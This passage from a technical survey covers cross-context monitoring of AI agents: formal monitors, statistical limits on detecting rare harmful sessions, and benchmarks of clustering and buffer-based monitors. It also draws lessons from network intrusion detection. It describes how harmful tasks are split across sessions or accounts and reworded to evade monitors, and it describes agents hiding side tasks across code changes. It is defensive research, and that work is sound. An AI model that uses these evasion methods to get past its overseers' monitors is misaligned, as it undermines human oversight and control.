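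A merged log must also list the read before the send and reach the monitor before the file leaves. If the scaffold merges logs overnight, the monitor can only report the theft the next morning. Schneider's rule is also too broad for a whole company, where somebody is always reading a file and somebody else is always sending one. A usable version would cover only files derived from customer records, so it needs lineage, a record of the data each file came from.

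*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor of this type for language-model agents. It turns rules such as "no refund without approval" into small state machines, which read the agent's tool calls and block the first one that breaks a rule. The check doesn't use a model, so the same record always gets the same verdict. Each counter covers only one session, so a cap on refunds limits each session but not the total across sessions. The rule language can test whether one agent reads data that another wrote, so it can express some rules about several agents, provided the record covers all of them.

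Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one, for example that every code change eventually gets a review. An unfinished log can't break such a rule, because the review may still come. ContrAgent decides whether the rule was broken when the session ends. A stream of sessions from many workers has no natural end, so a cross-context monitor needs a deadline. "No change goes a week without review" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it.

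### Leaks that even a full log may not show

Suppose the invoice agent posts a public message every evening, either "on schedule" or "delayed", and the company wants this message to reveal nothing about which customers owe money. On Tuesday the agent posted "delayed". Whether that was a leak depends on what the agent would have posted if the debts had been different and everything else the same. Tuesday's log doesn't contain this information, even if it includes everything from every context.

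*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named this type of rule. A hyperproperty classifies whole systems as allowed or forbidden, based on the set of all runs each could produce, while an ordinary rule classifies single runs. The main example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users observe. Whether one run is acceptable then depends on whether the system could also have produced another run, with the secret commands removed. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined are hyperproperties, but the class isn't limited to secrecy, since it also includes the average response time over all runs.

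A merged log can still expose some leaks. A strict rule called noninterference requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to an outsider continue to look the same. If the company has logs of two evenings that differed only in the customers' debts, and the messages differ, the pair breaks the rule. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) notes that, for a fixed set of runs, checking all pairs is enough to find violations. But Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues explain in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) that no set of logs can certify that a system never leaks, because the next run may leak.

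The strict rule also fits language models badly because scaffolds usually sample a model's output with some randomness, and two messages can differ even when no secret influenced them. A more tolerant rule requires only that every run have a possible matching run, one with different secrets that looks the same from outside. Stucki and colleagues prove that, for a large class of rules with this "for every run there exists another" form, a monitor that knows nothing about the system can never reach a verdict. It can't report a violation, because the matching run may appear later, and it can't declare the system clean, because a later run may have no match.

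A monitor can prove more if it knows something about the system. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) adds a generator, a function that constructs runs for the monitor to compare with the observed one. For the monitor to prove a leak in the evening messages, the generator has to cover at least every run the agent could produce with harmless secrets. If none of the constructed runs ends in "delayed", then no real run with harmless secrets does.

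For an AI agent, the obvious generator is a rerun of the agent with the customers' debts changed. Twenty reruns that all end in "on schedule" would be good evidence of a leak but not proof, because reruns sample only some of the things the model might do.

Most defences against leaks enforce a broader rule instead. A ban on sending anything after reading a secret is a safety property that prevents the leak, but it also blocks messages that reveal nothing. CaMeL's labels had the same drawback in Dongol's model, where they blocked an honest reply along with a dishonest one.

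### Adding up weak evidence

Schneider's theorem concerns rules that a run clearly breaks or doesn't. Most monitors deal in suspicion, and weak suspicions from several sessions can add up. Bayes' theorem gives the sum in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

log-odds after = log-odds before + Σ ln [ P(session *i*, if there is a plan) / P(session *i*, if there isn't) ].

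Suppose that one job consists of twenty sessions and that 1 job in 10,000 is harmful. The starting log-odds of harm are ln(1/9,999), or about −9.21. Each session contains weak evidence, perhaps a slightly odd request for a file, that adds 0.5 to the log-odds. This means that the session's contents are about 1.65 times as likely in a harmful job as in a harmless one.

A monitor that reads one session ends at log-odds of −8.71, or a probability of about 0.02%. An alarm at that level would be wrong about 6,000 times for every time it was right. A monitor that reads all twenty sessions ends at +0.79, or about 69%, having passed one half at the nineteenth. The whole gain comes from adding up the evidence across sessions, since the sessions themselves are the same in both cases.

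This example assumes that the sessions are independent once we know whether the job is harmful. But real sessions in the same job share a user, a codebase and a style of writing briefs. A company's own security testers may produce twenty sessions that all look slightly odd for one innocent reason, and a monitor that adds 0.5 for each session counts that reason twenty times. If the twenty sessions carry as much information as ten independent ones, the probability that the job is harmful is about 1.5% instead of 69%.

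The example also assumes that the monitor knows which twenty sessions to add. An orchestrator's records may show which sessions belong to its workers, but when sessions are spread across accounts, somebody has to work out which ones belong together.

### Searching for sessions that belong together

The simplest search compares every session with every other. With *n* sessions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 sessions make about 5 billion. A test that wrongly links one pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Testing every group of twenty is infeasible because there are about 4 × 10⁸¹ of them.

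Before language models, security researchers met the same difficulty in intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in computer logs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to ask how often an alarm is right. If *p* is the share of cases that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

P(harmful, given an alarm) = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

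Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each, so *p* is 2 in 100,000. Even with perfect recall, only 66% of alarms are correct at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% are correct at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Recall matters much less. If it falls to 70% while the false positive rate stays at 1 in 100,000, 58% of alarms are still correct. Axelsson thought that operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were wrong, but he relied on studies of power stations and mills because nobody had tested this in computer security.

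The base rate is far lower for pairs of sessions. One plan of twenty sessions contains 190 pairs, which is about 4 in every 100 million pairs. If a test catches all 190 and wrongly flags one pair in a million, 3.7% of its alarms are correct. For half its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one pair in about 26 million.

These figures come from treating each alarm separately, which is too pessimistic. The 190 correct alarms each link two of the same twenty sessions. If the 5,000 false alarms were random, they would be scattered over 100,000 sessions and seldom have a session in common, so an analyst who looked for clusters would find the plan quickly. But false alarms aren't random, and an accounting team's ordinary work also produces a dense cluster of them.

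Lineage removes most of the comparisons. If the 100,000 sessions belong to 5,000 jobs with twenty workers each, there are only 950,000 pairs within jobs, and a test with the same error rate gives about one false alarm. But comparing sessions only within jobs misses any plan that crosses from one job to another.

### Knowing that something is there

A defender can first ask an easier question: do the 100,000 sessions include any harmful ones? Suppose a monitor gives each session a suspicion score, scaled so that the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful sessions follow the same curve, shifted upward by μ. How large must μ be for the defender to detect that some sessions are harmful?

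Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, write the harmful share as *n*^(−β) and the shift as μ = √(2*r* ln *n*), so β measures how rare the harmful sessions are and *r* how strongly they stand out. For β between ½ and ¾, as *n* grows, a reliable test exists if *r* is greater than β − ½, and every test fails if *r* is below that boundary. For rarer harmful sessions, with β between ¾ and 1, the boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))². Ingster had derived the boundary in earlier work. Donoho and Jin contributed a practical test that works everywhere above the boundary and doesn't require knowing how many harmful sessions there are or how strongly they stand out.

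The test grew out of a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at many significance levels and take the largest surprise:

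HC = max over α of √*n* × (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

The statistic is called higher criticism. For faint signals, the best place to look is at scores near 2μ, even though harmful sessions are most common near μ. Harmful and harmless sessions are both rare near 2μ, but harmful ones make up a larger share there than they do near μ.

If 100 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, the harmful share is 1 in 1,000, so β = 0.6. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) gives the corresponding thresholds for identifying which sessions are harmful.

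| What the defender wants to know | Condition | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any sessions are harmful | *r* > β − ½ = 0.1 | 1.52 |
| Which sessions are harmful, for most of them | *r* > β = 0.6 | 3.72 |
| Exactly which ones, with no errors | *r* > (1 + √(1 − β))² ≈ 2.66 | 7.83 |

So across a wide range, roughly 1.5 to 3.7 standard deviations, a defender can in principle know that harmful sessions are present but not which ones they are. That knowledge might justify a tighter policy or a wider investigation, but not closing anybody's account. Even at 3.72, a monitor that flags every score above that value catches only about 50 of the 100 harmful sessions and also flags about 10 harmless ones.

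The first threshold is too optimistic for a collection of this size, because the theorem describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. At a shift of 1.52, about 135 harmless sessions score above 3, give or take 12 by chance, and the harmful ones add only about 7. At that shift, no test could bring the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates much below 40%. Detection is much easier at a shift of 2.5, where about 39 sessions score above 3.5, compared with the 23, give or take 5, expected by chance.

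Donoho and Jin (2015) write in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* that the change from nearly impossible to fairly easy detection is comparatively narrow in large samples. They warn that the sample needed close to the boundary can become enormous. The test did well in their simulation with a million scores, 1,000 signals and a shift of about 2.

The model also assumes that the scores are independent, that every harmful session has the same shift, and that the defender knows exactly how harmless scores behave. The last assumption is probably the weakest for AI agents. If 0.15% of harmless sessions scored above 3 instead of the 0.135% the model assumes, that would add 15 sessions above 3, more than the harmful sessions add at a shift of 1.52. A new software release that makes honest agents behave a little differently could suddenly cause such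 a change. Donoho and Jin found a similar mismatch in gene data and rescaled the scores to fit what they observed, but rescaling helps only if the harmless scores still have the shape the model assumes.

Under these bell curves, a harmful session adds μ²/2 to the log-odds on average, so the average of 0.5 in the twenty-session example corresponds to a shift of 1, which is below the boundary. Those twenty sessions brought the probability of harm to 69% because they were known to belong to one job. If a hundred such sessions lay unmarked among 100,000, no test on the scores alone could do much better than guessing, because the monitor wouldn't know which scores to add together.

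Besides scoring each session, a defender can look for resemblances between sessions. The 2015 review applies higher criticism to all 499,500 pairwise correlations among 1,000 simulated variables. The test detected hidden groups of between 5 and 135 weakly correlated variables without having to flag any single pair. But it had 500 observations of each variable, and a session happens only once, so the method would suit long-lived accounts better than single sessions.

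### Prompts or event logs

A cross-context monitor also needs a choice of material, since it can seldom read everything. Azarafrooz argues for the prompts that come in over the event logs that come out, and supports this with a theorem from information theory. Let *G* be an attacker's goal, *P* the prompts he sends, *E* what the agent executes and *L* the resulting log. Suppose each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor, so that they form a chain *G* → *P* → *E* → *L*. The data processing inequality then gives

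*I*(*G*; *P*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *E*) ≥ *I*(*G*; *L*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. Each step can lose information and none can restore it. An agent may refuse a request, lack permission for it or fail to find the file, and the log then shows little of what the attacker wanted. A request to summarize a configuration file and post the summary to an outside address states a purpose that a log entry for an outgoing connection doesn't.

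The inequality is correct, but the chain it assumes often doesn't hold. In a prompt injection, the hostile goal enters through a file the agent reads, while the user's prompt is benign. If the orchestrator misbehaves on its own, the goal arises inside the agent, and the incoming prompts may contain no trace of it. In both cases, the log can reveal more about the goal than the prompts do.

Even where the chain holds, the inequality describes what a perfect reader could learn. That reader could work out everything the agent would do from the prompts, so the log would add nothing. A real monitor relies on the wording of the prompts, which an attacker can change with almost no effort. The attacker has less control over the effects, because stealing payment details means getting them out of the company, whatever the request calls them. A real monitor may therefore learn more from a logged connection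 to an unfamiliar server than from twenty harmless-sounding briefs.

The comparison is also between all the prompts and all the logs, so it doesn't show that the prompt of one session reveals more than the joined logs of twenty. A defender who can keep both kinds of record will have at least as much information about the goal as either kind contains alone. This follows from information theory without assuming any chain.

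## Experiments on monitors when work is split across contexts

The first experiments on splitting harmful tasks kept all the pieces in one conversation. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, took 50 harmful agent tasks, in categories such as fraud and harassment, and divided them into subtasks that looked harmless one at a time. GPT-4o refused about half of the tasks when it received them whole but only 10% when it received them in pieces, and it still completed most of what it accepted. The paper then tested whether ordinary language models, used as monitors, could infer from the sequence of subtasks that the user meant harm. The best reached 86% accuracy. Mixing in unrelated harmless subtasks lowered accuracy drastically, and neither better prompts nor combining several monitors reliably raised it.

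GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the refusal rates are mostly history. The difficulty for monitors has lasted longer. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, reused 582 harmful task sequences from the 2025 research and tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts. Several of these monitors read a conversation cumulatively, so each new judgment takes in everything that came before. On split tasks, monitors that judged the agent's latest action in this way reached an AUC of 0.95. (AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

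That result is less encouraging once timing is considered. Pramod and colleagues mark a window in each harmful transcript, from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In split tasks, the median window is ten messages long. All 17 monitors were poor at raising their first alarm inside it. AUC gives full credit for an alarm even if it interrupts harmless work before the window opens or comes after the harm is done.

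In the same tests, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52 on prompt injections, while those that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. The test design probably explains most of this gap. The harmless cases contained the same injected text, which the agent ignored, so a monitor that looks for hostile content finds it in both harmless and harmful cases.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied monitoring across a user's history instead of within one conversation. A safety classifier that read single prompts got an AUC of 0.60 on split requests, and 0.76 after training on examples of them. Their alternative searched a history of 10 to 400 prompts for the user's most suspicious ones and gave up to 30 of them to a classifier together. With Llama-3-70B as the classifier, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the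 smaller trained classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the classifier can use the extra prompts. Large numbers of harmless prompts in the history still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier.

In all these tests, the monitor received requests already grouped by conversation or account. Brown and colleagues discuss attackers who change accounts but did not test this case. The 2025 work also did not determine what a monitor would cost to run on heavy traffic that is nearly all harmless.

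### Pooling evidence across accounts

In May 2026, researchers published a monitor that looks for related requests without knowing who sent them. To test it, they built an attack that split hard cybersecurity tasks among instances with narrow contexts. A standard single-context monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

Their own monitor handles each request in five steps:

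1. A quick check scores how suspicious the request looks by itself.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier requests and assigns the request to the nearest.
4. It adds the request to the evidence for that cluster, where the most suspicious items come first.
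5. If the request or the cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a language model reads the cluster's top evidence and decides whether to allow the request.

Suppose five accounts each ask about the same obscure server program, and each request scores a little higher than normal. None would trigger a review alone, but all five end up in one cluster, and the judge in the last step reads them together. The designers instruct the judge to work out first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to give more weight to repetition across sessions. Honest security testers also repeat themselves across sessions, and the designers acknowledge in the judge's instructions that the policy is deliberately strict and can block legitimate defensive work.

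The third step reduces the number of comparisons. With *n* requests and *M* clusters, the monitor makes about *nM* comparisons, so 100,000 requests and 1,000 clusters need 100 million, instead of the 5 billion needed to compare every pair. Doubling the requests would double the comparisons if the number of clusters stayed the same, whereas the number of pairs would quadruple. This advantage shrinks if new traffic keeps creating new clusters.

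The monitor saves work by comparing requests only within the same cluster, so it is best at finding repeated or similar requests, such as many attempts on one target. It could miss the invoice theft, because the two halves may not resemble each other and an embedding of the wording doesn't track the file that connects them.

The researchers ran both monitors on simulated data-centre traffic. A campaign here means one attack with all its conversations.

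| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context | 55% | 1.47% |

In the more realistic of the two mixtures, pooling evidence caught about 11 more campaigns in every hundred at the same false positive rate. The researchers report that this advantage narrows when there is a very large amount of harmless traffic. The table doesn't show how quickly it narrows, because its two halves use different false positive rates.

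A false positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals in a million harmless conversations. In the test mixture, that million would come with 10,000 attack conversations. If the monitor also flagged 65.8% of those, 31% of its alarms would be correct. That assumption is generous, because the monitor can catch a campaign by flagging only one of its conversations. Real traffic presumably contains far fewer attacks. With about 100 attack conversations per million and the same detection rate, there would be roughly 66 correct alarms and 14,700 false ones, so only 0.4% would be correct. A provider couldn't sensibly close accounts based on alarms that are so rarely correct. It might send the alarms to human reviewers, but the attack may well finish before anyone reads the case.

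The best argument for pooling is that it flags fewer harmless conversations at high recall. To catch 85.0% of campaigns in the larger mixture, the clustering monitor flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the single-context monitor flagged 9.01%. Per million harmless conversations, that is 43,000 refusals instead of 90,100.

It also caught attacks earlier. The researchers counted how many harmful steps an attacker completed before the monitor flagged one, and their summary figure fell from 37.2 to 25.4, or about 32%. However, missed campaigns count at their full length, and the monitor with the lower figure also caught more campaigns (85.0% against 68.3%), so part of the gain may come from catching additional campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner. Ordinary users saw little delay because the judge rarely ran, and about 99% of traffic needed only the score and the comparison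 with cluster centres, which added negligible waiting time.

Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months, across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. Because of their results, the final version assigns a request to several related clusters instead of one and removes duplicates from the evidence before the judge reads it. When testers tried to mislead the judge itself, the monitor still caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which it wasn't built to do, because people reuse variants of the same attempt across sessions. A determined attacker could still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

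### One log and three ways to read it

Each scenario in CSTM-Bench, an April 2026 benchmark by Azarafrooz, is a log of one agent's sessions, so the monitor doesn't have to find the right sessions and only has to decide whether the log contains an attack. Each set has 54 scenarios: 26 attacks, 14 examples of ordinary work, and 14 examples of legitimate work structured like an attack, such as a long run of approvals that ends with one more request.

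Three monitors, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged these logs. The first read each session alone and raised an alarm if any session looked bad. The second read the whole log at once, and the third read a buffer of up to 50 selected messages. A second set of logs contains the same scenarios, but with the attack sessions reworded by another model to get past the first monitor.

| What the judge reads | Attacks caught, first set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
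|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because that judge also raised alarms on 12 of the 28 harmless scenarios, or 43%. On the harder set, it caught 54% of attacks and raised the same false alarms, since the harmless scenarios hadn't changed. That is only a little better than flagging scenarios at random. The rewording was meant to make this judge do worse, so its decline is less informative than that of the whole-log judge, which the rewording didn't target.

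Reading everything didn't help, even though the logs fit in the model's context window and contained every session that the per-session judge had read. The largest single message collection was about 133,000 tokens, and the model could take a million.

The totals don't show which attacks each judge missed. On the harder set, twelve attacks got past the per-session judge. The whole-log judge caught five of these, mostly attacks that left matching traces in several sessions, but it missed six others that the per-session judge caught. Azarafrooz attributes these misses to dilution. When a log holds one suspicious session among twenty or more that look like authorized work, a judge that gives a single verdict on the log may settle on "routine but a bit noisy". The per-session judge reads the suspicious session without the authorized-looking ones that could outweigh it.

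This loss plausibly comes from how language models use long inputs, since an ideal reader could ignore the surplus text. CSTM-Bench doesn't test this explanation directly, because it never varies the amount of harmless text while keeping an attack the same. Other results are consistent with it. Pramod and colleagues cite two from 2026. In the first, Arike and colleagues found that monitors often do better when they see less. In the second, Hills and colleagues studied an agent that spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Giving the monitor more history didn't catch the agent, but a monitor that tracked accumulating suspicion did. The clustering monitor also flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer record of the current conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens.

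### What the buffer selects

The buffer chooses messages by how far they stray from the agent's job. Before any traffic arrives, a language model turns the agent's policy into example sentences that comply with it. An embedding model maps these sentences to points, and the monitor summarizes the points as a cloud with centre *μ* and covariance *Σ*, which describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. A new message, embedded as *x*, gets the score

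*s*(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

The monitor scores each message by its distance from the centre of the compliant examples, giving less weight to directions in which compliant messages vary a lot. It adds the message to its buffer if the score exceeds a threshold that 90% of the compliant examples fall below. If the buffer exceeds 50 entries, the monitor merges the two that are closest together, after adjusting for their weights, and keeps the text of the more suspicious one. The judge then reads the remaining messages, starting with the most suspicious.

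However, each attack scenario contains only 22 to 40 messages, so the 50-place buffer never fills up. The size limit that gives "bounded memory" its name therefore made no difference to which attacks the method caught. Its advantage over the whole log must come from the admission threshold, the order of the messages, or the prompt, which Azarafrooz changed to suit the new input. He lists the prompt's effect as an open question. Until someone tests the three separately, the result supports filtering and ranking in general more than it supports this particular memory.

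The numbers are also small. On the harder set, the buffer and the whole log led to different verdicts on eight attacks, and the buffer led to the right one on seven of them. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as directional, and he used one model family and first-draft prompts throughout. He works at Intrinsec AI, a security company that has released an open-source plugin that uses much the same selection method.

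The buffer held up against the rewording, but this result also calls for caution because the rewording was designed to defeat a different monitor, the per-session judge. Many of the tests of isolation had the same weakness.

### Tests from the second half of 2026

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, came closest to a replication in August. They tested a similar buffer, with 20 places, on new data and compared it with a per-session detector and with their own method, which keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components that various kinds of harm require. After each session, a model reads only what the agent produced and marks which components it contains. The monitor keeps every mark, so the inventory after *k* sessions is

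*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₖ,

where each *v* is a row of ones and zeros. A component that appears once stays on the list, and further harmless sessions can't remove it or average it away. The monitor flags the user once the inventory covers a set fraction of any harmful list.

This rule can connect dissimilar parts that the clustering monitor may miss. In the invoice theft, a list might include both collected payment details and a working way to send them out. But the rule only covers plans that the experts thought of beforehand.

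The per-session detector caught 44.6% of the harmful histories, the buffer 72.0% and the inventory 75.0%. These rates are consistent with a test of 168 harmful and 168 harmless histories, in which the three methods caught 75, 121 and 126 of the harmful ones. Most of the gain therefore comes from looking across sessions, and the inventory's five extra catches could easily be chance. The inventory would also have flagged six harmless histories, or 3.6%. At that rate, it would raise about 36,000 false alarms per million harmless users, so its precision would be much lower where attackers are rare than in this test, where they make up half the users.

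Isak and Dressman, unlike Azarafrooz, stress-tested the buffer by crowding the history with repeated material. At the highest level of crowding, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while the inventory's fell from 73% to 66%. Recall at the levels in between was erratic, and at one level the buffer did better than the inventory, with 71% compared with 62%. Isak and Dressman write in their introduction that diluting the history with harmless sessions weakens the buffer, but they report in their results that all three detectors held fairly steady. None of the three reads a whole history at once, so that steadiness doesn't contradict Azarafrooz's finding about long logs.

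Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, looked at a single multi-agent job in July. They built a test in which three agents each contributed part of a harmful program, and varied how much evidence of harm remained in each part. They also proved a limit on any monitor that sees only one part:

recall − false positive rate ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the total variation distance between the harmful and harmless parts, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kinds of traffic give to any set of texts. If *ε* is 0.05 and the monitor may flag 1.47% of harmless parts, it can catch at most 6.47% of harmful ones, however capable the model behind it is.

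In the experiments, a trained detector recognized divided attacks with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 when the parts contained some suspicious material, but its AUC fell to about 0.50 when each part looked ordinary. It was still 0.50 when the detector was given the parts joined into one text. A check on whether the parts could be grouped and ordered into one object reached 1.00, though the test was well suited to that check. Joining contexts alone therefore didn't help this detector, because the joined text still wasn't in a form that made the harm recognizable.

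Hu and Wang also tried a gate that reads the assembled program before it runs. It stopped the attack in all 200 runs, 50 on each of four models. They gave the gate a description of the program's form in advance, and they call the result a ceiling on how well a defence could perform. A more practical monitor, trained only on harmless output and not given that description, reached an average AUC of 0.874.

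### How far the numbers carry

The clustering monitor and the buffer both gather the most suspicious material from many sessions and give a judge a short selection, and each did better than a judge confined to one session. They address different problems, though, because the buffer starts with a log already assembled for one agent, while the clustering monitor has to find the related sessions among many others. Their false positive rates aren't comparable either. The buffer wrongly flagged 3 of 28 scenarios, each containing many sessions, whereas the clustering monitor's 1.47% is a rate per conversation.

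All these tests use artificial attacks, and most of the harmless traffic is artificial too. This matters more for the measured rates than for comparisons between monitors on the same data. Simulated harmless users may be more varied or more uniform than real ones. For example, a thousand real students with the same security assignment would form a dense cluster of suspicious requests. The simulated attacks may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Conversations generated by one scaffold may share phrasing that makes them easier to group than a real attacker's, but real attackers may be less careful than a research team that knows how the monitor works.

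A monitor can also score well on a benchmark by picking up on features unrelated to whether a transcript is harmful. Hu and Wang trained a classifier on R-Judge, an existing set of agent transcripts, using only features of the transcripts' length. It reached an AUC of 0.94, nearly as good as a classifier that used the content. When they matched the lengths of the attacks to those of harmless transcripts, the length classifier's performance dropped to chance. Azarafrooz took some care to avoid this kind of flaw by padding harmless messages as well as hostile ones, but nobody has run an equivalent check on the clusters.

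Most of the experiments also assume that a person splits the task, often someone who uses several accounts and wants to hide the connection. Only the work by Hills and colleagues comes close to covering an orchestrator that misbehaves on its own. The clustering monitor may work better than its results suggest for a company that runs the scaffold, since the company's own records can link the workers. It may work worse for a model provider that serves unrelated accounts and handles far more than a hundred harmless conversations per attack.

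A provider could measure part of this by running a monitor silently on its real traffic and having people review a sample of the alarms, which would give a usable estimate of the false positive rate. Recall would be much harder to estimate, because the campaigns the monitor missed would look like everything else it didn't flag.

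## What network intrusion detection learned from joining logs

Network security has a record of monitors in ordinary use over many years, which none of those experiments provides. Since about 1990, people defending computer networks have had to find intruders who spread their work over many machines, and some defenders have published what happened when they joined the machines' logs. One machine's log corresponds to one session's transcript, and a detector that reads only that log corresponds to a single-context monitor.

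### One intruder, several account names

Suppose each of a company's ten computers raises an alarm after five failed logins. An intruder who tries three wrong passwords on each one causes thirty failures and no alarm. Snapp and colleagues (1991), in *DIDS (Distributed Intrusion Detection System)*, designed a system that could catch this. A monitor on each computer and another on the network report to a central director, which adds up the failures. The director could flag thirty failures across the company within a few minutes, even though the three on any one computer look like a forgotten password.

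The director can count failures without identifying who caused them, but it needs more information to follow someone who has got in. If a person logs in to one machine as "guest", connects from there to a second machine as "smith", and then switches to the administrator's account, "root", the logs show three users. DIDS assigns the person one network-wide identity at the first login and keeps it through later connections and changes of account, so the director can analyze all the actions together.

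That works only while the monitors can see every connection. In *Detecting Credential Compromise in Enterprise Networks*, Javed (2016) gives an example from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A user logs in to a laboratory machine from an outside computer. From the same computer, the user also connects to a second outside computer, and from there to another laboratory machine. The laboratory can log both connections to its own machines, but it has no record of the connection between the two outside computers.

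Even inside the laboratory, accounts were hard to match to people. Of the 2,491 user accounts that logged in remotely in 2015, Javed could match only 834 (34%) to an entry in the central staff directory. Research groups ran their own servers and created their own accounts, and several people could share an account.

Heberlein (2012), who wrote the DIDS network monitor, recalls in *DIDS* that the US Air Force eventually deployed the monitor and a central director across the whole service. He gives no detection rates, so his account shows that joining logs at that scale was feasible but not how well it worked.

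### Joining by shape, by purpose and by cause

Staniford-Chen, Cheung and colleagues write in *GrIDS* (1996) that DIDS joined data only to follow users and didn't analyze the pattern of activity. Their system, GrIDS, draws a graph of computers and the connections between them. Suppose computer A contacts B and C, and within thirty seconds B contacts D and C contacts E. GrIDS puts all four connections in one graph because each new one shares a computer with an earlier one and comes soon after it. The graph branches like a tree, which is the shape a worm makes as it copies itself from machine to machine. Under the paper's example rules, a graph of four to seven computers produces a report and a graph of eight produces an alarm.

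The team ran an early version on their own local network for several weeks. They could tune it to detect a worm within seconds if they accepted one or two false alarms a day, but they thought it was too early for a proper evaluation.

Each department in GrIDS builds its own graph and passes a summary upward, so that no central computer has to receive every connection. In one of the paper's examples, a chain of activity crosses three departments and touches two, five and three computers. None of the departments' graphs looks suspicious. The graph one level up shows only three points in a row, which also looks harmless, but the summaries include the number of computers, and the total of ten would exceed the limit of eight. The designers had to decide in advance to include that number. An orchestrator that receives a 200-word answer from each worker has the same problem, because a worker may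 leave out a detail that seems minor but matters in combination with another worker's.

Comparing events by shape doesn't help when two related events look nothing alike. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (Cui, 2002) sets out in full a method by Ning, Cui and Reeves for linking such events. The method describes each type of alert by its prerequisites, which must be true for the attack to succeed, and its consequences, which may be true if it does. Suppose one alert reports that an outsider has found an outdated mail server on machine 7. An hour later, another reports an attack on machine 7 that works only against outdated mail servers. The method links the two alerts because the consequence of the first matches the prerequisite of the second.

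Cui expected linked alerts to be correct more often than isolated ones, and in the experiments, focusing on linked alerts considerably reduced the false alert rate. To see why, suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts are true, and that 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones link to another alert. An analyst who reads only linked alerts sees 45 true and 19 false, so 70% are correct instead of 5%, but the analyst misses five attacks. The gain disappears if false alerts link as often as true ones, which can happen when one innocent cause, such as a scheduled backup, sets off several types of alert in a row.

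The method can't link a type of alert until somebody has written its prerequisites and consequences by hand. Isak and Dressman's component lists for AI monitors have the same limit.

A third approach starts from the damage and works backward. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes BackTracker, a tool from 2003 that records which programs start other programs and which files they read and write. Given one suspicious file, it finds the program that wrote the file, the program that started that one, the files both had read, and so on, until the chain reaches the point where the intruder came in. It identifies files by an internal number, so renaming a file doesn't break the chain. King and Chen tried it on several real attacks against honeypots, machines set up to attract intruders, and in each case it highlighted the entry point.

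In the invoice job, an investigator could start from the file that left the company, find the worker that sent it, and trace the file back to the worker that collected the payment details. The wording of the briefs wouldn't matter. But BackTracker can help explain a theft only after another system or a person has noticed it.

HOLMES, a system from 2019, uses the same kind of record to raise alarms. It matches small suspicious events to the usual stages of a break-in, such as entry, gaining privileges and removing data, and alerts an analyst when causally connected events cover enough stages. A program reading a sensitive file doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, but it may if the same chain of events began with an unfamiliar connection and ended with a transfer out of the network.

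### Eight years of password guessing

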